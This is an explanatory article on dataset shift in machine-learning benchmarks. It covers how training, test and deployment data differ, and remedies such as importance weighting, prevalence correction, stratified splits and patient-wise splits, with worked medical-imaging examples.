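# Dataset shift in machine-learning benchmarks: population, annotation, acquisition and selection differences, and their remedies

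## Four ways training, test and deployment data can differ

A machine-learning benchmark is a collection of labelled examples with a fixed way of scoring models on it. Developers fit a model to one part of the collection, the training set, and score it on the other, the test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarises the rules by saying that developers may do anything with the training set, and that models are ranked by their results on the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how such tests grew from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating models, so that researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score.

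A benchmark score is useful outside the benchmark only if the test set resembles the data the model will receive in use. Dataset shift is a difference between two datasets in how often each combination of input and label occurs (their joint distribution). The term comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Its preface gives the example of a spam filter that took years to build, during which the spam changed.

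The assumption of resemblance sits inside the learning procedure as well as the scoring. As Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a learning algorithm looks for a function f with a small expected loss over everyone to whom it will apply. Nobody can compute that quantity, so the algorithm minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand:

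R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The average over a set of examples is a good estimate of the average over the population of interest when the examples come from that population. When they come from a different one, collecting more from the same source does not remove the error.

### Three comparisons

Reports of a shift can concern three different pairs of datasets, and people often confuse them.

If developers randomly split one collection into a training set and a test set, both sets follow the same distribution, so there is no shift between them. A model may still do worse on the test set, but this is due to overfitting, which means the model has learned chance patterns in its training examples.

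For a hospital or a bank, the comparison that matters is between the test set and deployment data, meaning the data the model receives in use. Usually nobody has made this comparison when the score comes out. Dockès and colleagues discuss a 2017 competition in which entrants predicted from CT scans whether a person would receive a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. The people scanned had to be smokers without recent medical problems such as pneumonia. A model could do well on held-out scans from that dataset but mistake the signs of another disease for cancer in an ordinary hospital.

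Researchers also compare one benchmark with another. *SAGE* (2026) introduces a set of endoscopy images from South Asia and reports how classifiers trained on two European collections performed on it. For classifiers trained on one of these collections, HyperKvasir, the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) fell by 0.75 with one type of neural network and by 0.67 with another. The paper classes this as population shift. But the researchers first had to map the European labels onto their own scheme and remove images whose class their dataset lacked, and the equipment may have differed too, so it is hard to say how much of the fall comes from differences between the patients.

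The term "test data" also causes confusion. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) and much of the theoretical literature use it to mean data from the environment where the classifier will run, not the held-out part of a benchmark.

### The underlying case, the record, the label and the selection

Separating the underlying case from the record of it helps to identify what has changed between two datasets. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, do this with four variables. Z is the underlying case, such as a patient's actual anatomy, which no one observes directly. X is the recorded input, such as a scan, which measures Z imperfectly. Y is the label. S is 1 for a case the collectors kept and 0 for one they dropped.

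Population shift is a change in P(Z), the distribution of cases. Annotation shift is a change in how the same case gets its label Y. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X∣Z), how a given case is recorded. Selection shift is a difference in which cases have S = 1, so that one dataset follows P(X, Y∣S = 1) and the other follows P(X, Y).

All four differences can affect an imaginary diagnostic classifier that classifies scans as showing disease or no disease. It is right for 95% of patients under 60 and 75% of patients over 60.

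**Population.** If 80% of the test patients are under 60, the reported accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91%. A clinic where only 30% are under 60 sees 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 75 = 81%. Neither the classifier nor its accuracy within either age group has changed. The shift can also flatter the model, since a clinic that treats nobody over 60 would see 95%. Had the developers published the two group figures, each clinic could have worked out its own average, which is importance weighting in its simplest form. (This supposes that the clinic's older patients resemble the older patients in the test set, and they may not.)

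**Annotation.** Now keep only the under-60s, so that the true accuracy is 95%, and flip 10% of the test labels at random. The measured accuracy becomes

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The first term covers cases where the classifier and the label are both correct. The second covers cases where both are wrong and therefore agree, so the prediction is scored as correct. Even a perfect classifier would score only 90% on these labels.

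Human labelling errors are seldom random. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of cases wrong and the test set's annotators make exactly the same errors, perhaps because they also labelled its training data and it learned their habits. Its measured accuracy is then 100%.

Annotation shift can occur even when no annotator makes a mistake. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz et al., 2024) describes a common rule in street-scene datasets by which a person astride a bicycle is labelled a pedestrian with one foot on the ground and a rider with both feet up. A dataset with a different rule would give the same photograph a different label, and adding more careful annotators would not remove the difference.

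**Acquisition.** A different machine scans the same patients. Suppose the classifier reports disease whenever a patch of the scan is brighter than 100 units, and the new machine records everything 20 units darker. A tumour that used to measure 115 now measures 95, and the classifier misses it. A harmless scar that used to measure 105 and cause a false alarm now measures 85, and the classifier correctly ignores it. Accuracy falls if such tumours are more common than such scars among the patients, and rises if they are less common.

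**Selection.** Suppose the classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test scans from the under-60s right. Raters disagree about 100 of these scans, and the classifier gets only 70 of those right. If the benchmark's makers drop the disputed scans, 880 correct answers remain out of 900. The score rises from 95% to 97.8%, but the classifier is no better at the cases a clinic would find difficult.

*HateCheck* (2020), a test for hate-speech detectors, used such pruning with the stated purpose of having unambiguous answers. Five annotators judged each of 3,901 cases, and on 22 of them fewer than four agreed with the intended label. *HateCheck* removed these and all other cases written from the same templates, 173 in total, to keep the coverage of target groups even. Removing that many cases can change a model's accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points.

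In other tasks the disputed share is much larger. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five judgements on whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. The annotators were unanimous on about 43% and split three to two on about 28%. These proportions don't represent Twitter as a whole, because the researchers deliberately picked many tweets on which a group of automatic classifiers disagreed. Still, keeping only the clear cases could discard much of a dataset like this. Classifiers did markedly worse on test tweets with low annotator agreement, and a manual reading suggested that most disputes came from real differences of interpretation, often over rhetorical questions, rather than from careless work.

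*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for automatic metrics that grade a model's writing. The metrics' correlation with human scores for style rose from 0.52 to 0.88 as human agreement increased.

The data missing from a benchmark is rarely a random sample. When Schwirten and colleagues removed ambiguous people from the test set of a pedestrian-detection benchmark, every metric improved for both detectors they had trained. The removed people were disproportionately those partly hidden behind something else, and a test of detectors for cars should include them. The ambiguity scores were a model's estimates of how annotators would have answered, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is as expected.

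### Prevalence

Another kind of change, prevalence shift, is common in medicine. The frequency of each class, P(Y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(X∣Y), stays the same.

Suppose that half of the under-60s in the test set have the disease, and that the classifier detects 92% of the sick and clears 98% of the healthy. Its accuracy is then 95%. In a screening clinic where only 5% have the disease, accuracy rises to 0.05 × 92% + 0.95 × 98% = 97.7%. But the share of positive reports that are correct drops from about 98% to about 71%, because a larger proportion of the people tested are healthy and can receive false positives. A doctor who acts on positive reports would therefore find the classifier less trustworthy in the clinic, despite its higher accuracy there.

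### Flaws that leave no gap

Developers often look for problems by comparing training and test scores, but this comparison cannot reveal a flaw that both sets share. If four-fifths of the patients in each of the imaginary classifier's training and test sets are under 60, the two sets match, but the classifier still scores 81% at the clinic.

A second dataset collected by another team is a better check, though not a sure one. Dockès and colleagues point out that if patients with severe symptoms are difficult to recruit, every team will have this difficulty, and all the datasets will underrepresent them. Cleaning can have the same effect. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, gives the example of handwriting collectors who discard illegible characters, when some characters may be more likely than others to be illegible. Castro and colleagues mention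 skin lesions, which doctors biopsy only if they look suspicious. A dataset labelled with biopsy results therefore underrepresents ordinary moles in both its training and test parts.

The damage from a skewed training sample becomes visible when the test data stay representative. *INCONVENIENT* (2026) deliberately creates this situation with 200 tabular datasets and around 15,500 scenarios in which the training data are a convenience sample, meaning the cases that were easiest to get. Predictive performance fell substantially across these tasks. Someone who had only the convenience sample and took the test set from it would have no representative data with which to detect the loss.

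Several shifts usually occur together. Castro and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a prostate cancer model trained on sharp 3-tesla research scans of mostly younger men, then used on conventional 1.5-tesla scans of men with a different mix of ages. Population and acquisition both change, and the model may have learned to predict cancer from image quality. In credit scoring, a lender learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved, and next year's applicants may differ from this year's. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) covers evaluation in this kind of setting, where the deployment population has changed and labels exist only for a selected part of the original population.

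Better measurement can also change the labels. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in oncology, in which more sensitive diagnostic tools change patients' recorded disease stage although their health is the same.

### Older names

Much of the literature uses an earlier vocabulary, which describes changes in X and Y without any Z behind them.

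| Shift | What changes | Nearest older name |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The underlying cases, P(Z) | Covariate shift |
| Annotation | How a case gets its label | Concept shift |
| Acquisition | How a case becomes a record, P(X∣Z) | Domain shift |
| Prevalence | Class frequencies, P(Y) | Prior probability, target or label shift |
| Selection | Which cases have S = 1 | Sample-selection bias |

Castro and colleagues say that their terms correspond only "roughly" to the older ones, and the imaginary classifier shows why. Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y∣X), the chance of each label for a given input, stays fixed. But if harmless signs of age look like disease on a scan, the chance of disease for a given image differs between young and old populations, so a change in the age mix also alters P(Y∣X). The darker scanner can alter it too. A brightness of 95 used to come mostly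 from healthy tissue and can now come from a tumour, even though every patient and diagnosis is the same. An analyst with only the scans and labels could easily report concept shift and look for a fault in the labelling. Telling such cases apart, and knowing which can be corrected, depends partly on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

The older names are also used inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found papers that define covariate shift as leaving P(Y∣X) fixed and another that defines it as changing P(Y∣X). They proposed standard definitions, but their own paper defines prior probability shift with P(X∣Y) held fixed and, in its conclusion, with P(Y∣X) held fixed. They also treat selection bias as a cause of shift rather than a type.

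Even careful definitions of dataset shift can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the same change can qualify as both covariate shift and prior probability shift, unless covariate shift is also defined to require that P(X∣Y) changes. For example, suppose no sick patient's scan ever looks like a healthy patient's. If the disease then becomes more common, P(X) and P(Y) both change while P(Y∣X) and P(X∣Y) stay the same.

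## Correcting a biased sample by reweighting, from 1979

Economists dealt with biased samples well before machine-learning researchers did. Suppose an economist wants to know how schooling affects women's wages. The data contain wages only for women who have jobs, and women who could earn little are more likely to stay at home. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, showed that the resulting bias is equivalent to that from leaving a variable out of a regression.

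Let a woman's potential wage be xβ + u, where x is her schooling and other recorded traits, β is the effect of those traits, and u is everything the survey did not record. Over all women with the same x, u averages zero. Among those who work it usually doesn't, so the expected wage becomes

E[wage∣x, works] = xβ + E[u∣x, works]

An ordinary regression omits the last term and attributes part of its effect to schooling. In Heckman's remedy, the analyst first models who works, using data on women with and without jobs, and uses this model to calculate each worker's expected u. (A woman whose traits make employment unlikely, but who works anyway, probably had an unusually good offer.) The analyst then adds this expected value to the wage regression as a variable. Heckman used these techniques to re-estimate his earlier model of female labour supply.

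The procedure applies only to linear regression. Its central idea is to estimate each case's chance of entering the sample and use that estimate to correct the sample. Zadrozny (2004) extended this idea to classifiers in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*.

### What selection leaves unchanged

Whether a correction is possible depends on what decided which cases entered.

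If the collectors select scans using only the input X, for instance by discarding blurred ones, the mix of scans changes. But among scans that look alike, the disease is as common among those kept as among those discarded. P(Y∣X) therefore stays the same, and the result is a covariate shift.

If the collectors select examples only by the label Y, P(X∣Y) stays the same instead. Medical researchers do this when they recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. The result is a prevalence shift, in which the sick people in the study resemble sick people in general but make up too large a share of the sample.

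When selection depends on X and Y together, it can change both P(Y∣X) and P(X∣Y). Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips, with 1 for heads, and collectors keep only the pairs with at least one head. Three equally likely pairs remain: (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Among them, P(Y=1∣X=1) is still 0.5, but P(Y=1∣X=0) is 1 because the collectors dropped (0,0). A model trained on these data learns that tails on the first coin guarantees heads on the second. It can score 67% on a held-out part of the selected data, but it will score 50% on new, unselected pairs. Benchmark makers select on both X and Y when they keep only cases on which annotators agree, or only cases that an earlier model got wrong.

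Selection can also change P(Y∣X) through a third variable. Dockès and colleagues simulate a model that estimates tumour volume from a CT image, where image values rise with both tumour volume and the dose of contrast agent. If patients with low doses are less likely to enter the dataset, a given image value corresponds to a smaller tumour in the dataset than in the general patient population. The model will then underestimate tumour volume in low-dose patients, even though patients weren't selected based on the image or the tumour.

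Adding the dose to the model's inputs would solve this problem, since selection would then depend only on the inputs. Zadrozny recommends including every variable that affected selection, even one with no direct bearing on the outcome. If selection depends on both X and Y and nobody recorded what determined it, she sees no hope of learning the true relation from the selected sample.

### Deriving the weights

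The expected loss shows how to correct a sample when correction is possible. Let p(x, y) be the probability of a case in the available data and q(x, y) its probability in the target data, where the model will be used. The quantity of interest is the average loss over the target. Multiplying and dividing by p turns it into an average over the available data:

Σ q(x, y) L(y, f(x)) = Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · L(y, f(x))

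The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w. With n available cases, the estimate of the target loss is

(1/n) Σ wᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The weight is q(x)/p(x) under covariate shift, because P(Y∣X) cancels, and q(y)/p(y) under prevalence shift, because P(X∣Y) cancels. For a sample selected on X, Zadrozny writes q(x)/p(x) as P(S=1)/P(S=1∣x), which gives more weight to cases that were unlikely to be selected, to make up for similar cases that were left out.

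The imaginary diagnostic classifier, which is right for 95% of patients under 60 and 75% of those over 60, provides an example. Its training and test sets contain 80% younger and 20% older patients, while the clinic has 30% and 70%. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each older patient a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. In a test set of 1,000, the classifier is right for 760 of the 800 younger patients and 150 of the 200 older ones. Its weighted accuracy is

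(0.375 × 760 + 3.5 × 150) / 1,000 = 81%

which is its true accuracy at the clinic.

Zadrozny tested the correction on a charity's donation records, where the average gift was 15.62. She drew 1,000 samples in which donors from the upper four of eight income levels had a 90% chance of being included and the others had a 30% chance. Richer donors gave more, so the unweighted averages were consistently too high. The weighted averages centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more from sample to sample.

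The extra variation comes from relying heavily on a few cases. In the clinic example, 200 older patients carry 70% of the total weight, so an unusual result among them has a large influence. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390

The 1,000 weighted cases provide roughly as much information as 390 cases from the clinic itself. The formula is approximate because it ignores differences between the groups in how much the loss varies. If the test set had contained only 10 older patients, each would need a weight of 70, and the effective sample size would be about 20.

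If the sample had no older patients, their weight would be 0.7/0, which is undefined. Reweighting the younger patients can't supply the missing information, and an analyst who averaged over them would report 95% for a clinic where the accuracy is 81%. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. Combinations can also be missing, as in a dataset of old men and young women, which covers both sexes and both age groups but contains no old women. The opposite mismatch does less harm, because cases of a kind that the target population lacks get a weight of zero and the analyst loses only some data.

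### Estimating the weights

Weights are easy to calculate for two age groups whose shares are known, but researchers have to estimate them when x is an image or a long list of measurements.

Zadrozny's method uses an unlabelled sample from the whole population. For example, a hospital may know the outcome of a treatment only for the patients who received it, but it also has records of its other patients. A classifier trained to predict which patients received the treatment estimates P(S=1∣x), and therefore the weights.

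Another approach is to estimate p(x) and q(x) separately and divide. Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, warned that small errors in p(x) can then produce very large weights. They proposed kernel mean matching, which skips the two distributions and looks for weights that make the training data resemble the target data on average. If Φ(x) is a list of features of x, the method chooses weights β that minimise

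‖ (1/m) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m′) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

The first average is over the m training cases and the second is over the m′ unlabelled target cases. Each weight must lie between zero and a ceiling B, and the weights must average close to one. If the only feature were whether a patient is over 60, the older patients in the example would need an average weight of 3.5 and the younger ones 0.375. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, lets the method use a very large set of features. With a suitable kernel, two distributions have the same average features only if they are identical.

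Huang and colleagues tried the method in 23 experiments with deliberately biased training samples. It improved on unweighted training in all 23 and was the most accurate method in 13, although one of its competitors used the true selection probabilities. Matching may have an advantage over using those probabilities because it also corrects chance differences in the sample. The method needs much more data when the required weights are large, and the computation it requires rises steeply with the number of cases. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) could run a version of it on only about 8,000 examples.

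### When weights help in training

Weighting a test score changes what it measures, so anyone with a biased test set has a reason to do it. In training, how much weighting helps depends on the model.

The main result comes from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). If no setting of the model can reproduce the true relation between inputs and outputs, the best weight with enough data is q(x)/p(x), the density of the input x in the target population divided by its density in the training sample. If some setting can, equal weights are best. For moderate-sized samples the best choice lies in between, and Shimodaira gives a criterion for finding it.

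An example that Huang and colleagues take from Shimodaira's paper shows why. The true relation is the curve y = −x + x³, and the model is a straight line. The training inputs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5 over the training inputs and −0.73 over the test inputs. Without weights, the model therefore predicts a rise where the curve mostly falls. A cubic model could fit the curve in both regions, so weights would only make its estimates noisier.

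Zadrozny classified learning methods by whether selection on X affects them even with unlimited data. She counted logistic regression, which models P(Y∣X) directly, as unaffected, though by Shimodaira's result this holds only if the logistic formula fits the true relation. Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, is affected. She tested both on a dataset in which people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample. As the samples grew, the gap between biased and unbiased training narrowed for logistic regression, while the error of naive Bayes trained on biased data rose.

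She also pointed out that selection distorts the evaluation of every method, even those whose training it doesn't affect, because a test score averages over all inputs. She concluded that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training. This is probably her paper's most useful conclusion for benchmarks, since a team can reweight published test results without changing the model.

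Later experiments fit Shimodaira's account. Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009), in *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching*, found that kernel mean matching gave its largest and most consistent gains when the fitted model was simpler than the data might suggest. Dockès and colleagues predicted whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked. They trained on 90,000 people and tested on 9,000 with a different age distribution. Reweighting helped a linear model but harmed gradient boosting, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees. Gradient boosting still did better than the linear model.

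### Large neural networks

Large neural networks can classify every training example correctly, and weighting the examples can then have almost no lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

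The networks had also learned similar decision boundaries. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Runs that used the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time.

Weighting has less effect the longer such networks train. Once a network classifies an example correctly, the usual loss falls roughly as e⁻ᵐ, where m measures how far the network's output is on the correct side of the boundary. Multiplying this loss by 256 has the same effect as lowering m by ln 256, or about 5.5, which is a large change when m is 2 but a small one after long training has made m much larger. Earlier theory, which covered only linear networks on separable data, had shown that the boundary settles where the margin between the classes is widest. Its position therefore depends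 on where the training examples lie and not on their weights.

Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of the effect of reweighting, presumably because it stops m from growing as much. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The strength of the correction then depends on a penalty that developers normally choose for other reasons. Discarding examples from one class changed the networks' predictions, and Byrd and Lipton suggest it as an alternative for those with enough data.

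The result depends on long training. When Byrd and Lipton adapted BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle with extreme weights. Developers usually stop after three or four passes, so weights may still matter in ordinary use, with an effect that depends on when training stops.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a theoretical explanation of these findings. The current understanding, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), is that when training is finite, the weights affect performance on new data through the margin and the balance between source and target data. The weights can therefore still be useful, but q(x)/p(x) lacks the simple justification it has when fitting a straight line. None of this affects weighted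 test scores, because computing them involves no training.

Tociu's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Selection bias in bioinformatics* (2026), compared kernel mean matching and another weighting method with nine other ways of adapting a model. Most such methods adapt a model to one test set, which may itself be biased, and developers must repeat the process when the test data change. Tociu instead adapted models once to a large unlabelled sample of the whole population, and importance weighting was a viable way to do this. Semi-supervised methods, in which a model labels new cases and learns from its most confident answers, tended to give the best results for adapting to an existing test set. Methods based on deep networks were more complex but less stable. The weighting methods used logistic regression, the kind of simple model that weights are most likely to help.

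### Estimating and correcting prevalence

If only the class frequencies have changed, developers can correct a classifier's output without retraining it. Suppose the classifier gives each case a probability p(y∣x) for each class. By Bayes' rule, the probability in the target population is

q(y∣x) = (q(y)/p(y)) · p(y∣x) / Σₖ (q(k)/p(k)) · p(k∣x)

where the sum runs over all classes k. Take a patient to whom a classifier gives an 80% chance of disease after training on data in which half the patients were sick. In a clinic where 5% are sick, the weights are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for disease and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for health. The corrected chance is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.38), or about 17%.

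In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described this formula as already well known. They also gave a procedure for when the new prevalence is unknown. It starts from a guess, corrects the classifier's probability for every unlabelled target case, averages the results to get the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This relies on the classifier's original probabilities being accurate.

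Lipton and colleagues need only the classifier's decisions, which may be biased or inaccurate. Their method, black-box shift estimation, uses the fact that under prevalence shift a fixed classifier makes each type of error at the same rate as before. Suppose that on labelled data it detects 90% of the sick (a sensitivity of 0.9) and wrongly reports disease in 20% of the healthy. If a share π of the target population is sick, the expected share of positive predictions is

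0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

When the classifier classifies 27% of the target cases as diseased, solving for π gives 0.07/0.7 = 10%. Using 27% as the prevalence would overestimate it almost threefold. Epidemiologists were using an estimator of this kind by 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. Their paper added guarantees about the estimator's error and applied it to modern image classifiers.

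With several classes, the calculation uses the confusion matrix C, where Cᵢⱼ is the share of labelled cases that belong to class j and that the classifier assigns to class i. If μ lists the share of target cases that the classifier assigns to each class, the importance weights are w = C⁻¹μ. Every class in the target data must also appear in the training data, and C must be invertible, which it is not if the classifier cannot distinguish certain classes.

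As a classifier gets worse, the estimate becomes unstable before it reaches the point where it cannot be calculated. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the share of positive predictions moves the estimate by 1.4 points. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.4, the same error would move it by 10 points. Chance can also produce impossible estimates. If the first classifier reported disease in only 18% of cases, below the 20% expected in an entirely healthy population, the estimated prevalence would be −3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before using the weights to retrain a model.

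Such retraining runs into the problem with neural networks described above. Byrd and Lipton note that the networks in the 2018 CIFAR-10 experiments trained for 10 passes, whereas some networks need up to 200 before their test accuracy settles. By then, the benefit of the weights has worn off. Applying Bayes' rule to the output avoids this problem because it leaves the network unchanged.

A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes P(X∣Y) has not changed. Suppose the disease is milder in the new patients, so the classifier now detects only 60% of cases. If 27% of its predictions were still positive, 17.5% of patients would be sick, but the calculation would still give 10%.

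A different kind of shift would also change the answer. If half the patients in the labelled data were sick, then 82% of the positive predictions there were correct, and 11% of the patients with negative predictions were sick. If these two figures stayed fixed, as they could under covariate shift, the prevalence would be 0.27 × 0.82 + 0.73 × 0.11, or about 30%. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, explains that without target labels nobody can know in advance which of the two shifts has occurred, although tests can check how well an assumption fits the inputs. Choosing between them requires other knowledge, usually about causes. If a disease produces the signs on a scan, prevalence shift is the more natural assumption.

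### Thirty medical tasks

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a group in Heidelberg examined how much harm uncorrected prevalence shifts do in 30 medical image classification tasks. The researchers varied the imbalance ratio (the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest) from 1 to 10 and looked at calibration, decision thresholds and performance metrics.

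A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of disease have it. A change in prevalence can destroy calibration, as it did for the patient whose chance fell from 80% to 17%, and it also moves the best decision threshold. In that clinic, a doctor who wants to act when disease is more likely than not should require an uncorrected output above 95%, not 50%.

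Class frequencies affect some metrics more than others. The largest deviations in the study were in accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely predictions and labels agree. For example, the classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 has an F1 score of 0.86 when half the patients are sick and 0.46 when there are ten healthy patients for every sick one. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same because each describes only one class. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, also stays the same. A difference in F1 between two benchmarks can therefore come entirely from their class frequencies, so developers who want to compare models across datasets should report at least one metric that does not depend on those frequencies.

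The group proposed a five-step workflow that uses the estimated prevalence at deployment to adjust the classifier and its evaluation. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) extended the study in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* and found that they could estimate the prevalence accurately and reliably from the data, so a hospital can use the workflow without labelling any of its own images. Their experiments suggest that the workflow could lead to better decisions and more reliable performance estimates than current practice. It assumes that the disease causes the appearance of the image and that this appearance stays the same. A new scanner introduced along with a new patient population would break the second assumption.

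## Stratified splits and held-out groups, from 1995

Reweighting adjusts a score after developers have split their data into training and test sets, but the split itself also affects the score. Kohavi's *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (1995) compared several ways of estimating accuracy in more than half a million runs of two learning algorithms.

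The simplest way to test a model on unseen data is the holdout method, which sets aside a random part of the data, often a third, as the test set. In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the data into k roughly equal parts, called folds. They train on all the folds but one, test on that one, and repeat until each fold has served as the test set. They then average the k scores to estimate performance on new data.

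Random division can skew accuracy estimates, as Kohavi demonstrated with a well-known set of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. His classifier always predicted the most common species in its training set, so it should be right a third of the time. Over 500 random holdouts, its average accuracy was only about 28%, because a species with extra flowers in the training set has fewer in the test set. If each test fold is a single flower, the accuracy is 0%, because removing a flower makes its species the rarest in the training set.

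### Stratifying by class and group

A stratified split prevents this imbalance. To put a share t of the data into the test set, developers

1. make a separate list of the cases in each class;
2. shuffle each list;
3. send the first t × n cases on each list to the test set, where n is the length of the list, and the rest to the training set.

To make k stratified folds, researchers list the examples in each class, shuffle each list, and assign its examples to the folds in turn. To stratify by a second property as well, such as age group, they make one list for every combination of class and age group.

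Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a disease. A random test set of 100 scans contains 5 of these on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 900/999) ≈ 2.1

If 5% of the scans in a dataset are diseased, about one in ten random test sets of 100 scans will contain two or fewer diseased scans, and slightly more than one in ten will contain eight or more. A classifier that calls every scan healthy would score 98% on a test set with two diseased scans and 92% on one with eight. A stratified test set always contains five, so this classifier would always score 95%.

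Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients are over 60, including 30 of the 50 with the disease. Stratifying by class and age gives every test set 3 older and 2 younger patients with the disease, plus 17 older and 78 younger patients without it. Developers can't stratify by many more properties. Adding sex and two types of scanner would split the 50 patients with the disease into eight groups of about six, too few to put one from each group in all ten test sets.

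In Kohavi's experiments, cross-validation with few folds underestimated accuracy because each model trained on much less data than was available. Stratification reduced this error and made the estimates slightly less variable. On a soybean dataset with many classes, it raised the two-fold estimate by 7%. Kohavi recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing between classifiers, even when computing power allowed more folds.

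According to *Cross-validation*, the data-splitting guide for the Python library scikit-learn, the developers added stratification to solve the engineering problem that some metrics are undefined when a fold contains no cases of a rare class. But stratification also makes the folds more alike, so the spread of scores between them understates the real uncertainty. In the example above, every test set has five diseased scans, but chance still determines which five, and each one changes the measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

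Kohavi defined accuracy as the probability of correctly classifying a random case drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Stratification helps to estimate that probability, which does not measure performance on data from elsewhere. If developers stratified the imaginary diagnostic classifier's data by age, its test score would stay closer to 91%, but its accuracy at the clinic with older patients would still be 81%.

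Stratified splits also leave selection bias in place. If the collectors dropped disputed scans before the split, neither the training set nor the test set contains any, however carefully the developers balance the rest.

### Several records from one patient

Medical datasets often contain several records from each patient. If the records are split at random, a model can score well on the test set by recognising patients from the training set. For example, if every patient has three records and a random fifth of all records goes to the test set, about 96% of the test records come from patients who also have records in the training set.

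*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people and an algorithm that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed doesn't cleanly separate the two groups, because one patient walks faster than one of the healthy people. An algorithm tested on people it has not seen is right about half the time. But if each person contributes ten records and the split ignores who they came from, accuracy is 100%, because the algorithm only needs to learn that the person who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy.

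A group split, also called a subject-wise split, prevents this by putting all of a patient's records on the same side. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025), a review of 44 studies, describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when they split the same dataset of brain scans by person instead of by slice. Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria for credible results.

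*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) tests the explanation more directly, using recordings of brain activity from people with and without depression. A simple classifier had an AUC of 0.9996 with a random split of short segments and 0.939 with a split by person. The researchers then trained a second classifier to recognise individuals, without any diagnoses. When they looked up the diagnosis of each person it identified, the AUC per person was 1.000, so identity alone was enough to produce a perfect score. The recordings probably also contain signs of depression, since the first classifier's AUC was still high with the split by person.

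Developers can make this mistake even when the dataset includes the information they need to avoid it. *MalariaNet* (2026) discusses a benchmark of 27,558 blood-cell images cut from about 200 patients' slides. Each filename includes the slide's identifier, yet developers usually split the cells at random. With an average of 138 cells per slide, almost every slide has cells in both the training and test sets.

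Grouping by patient requires correct patient identifiers, and it misses copies of a record filed under different names. *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* (2026) therefore removes duplicates first, by comparing the decoded audio rather than the filenames. Without this step, several models scored an implausible 100%.

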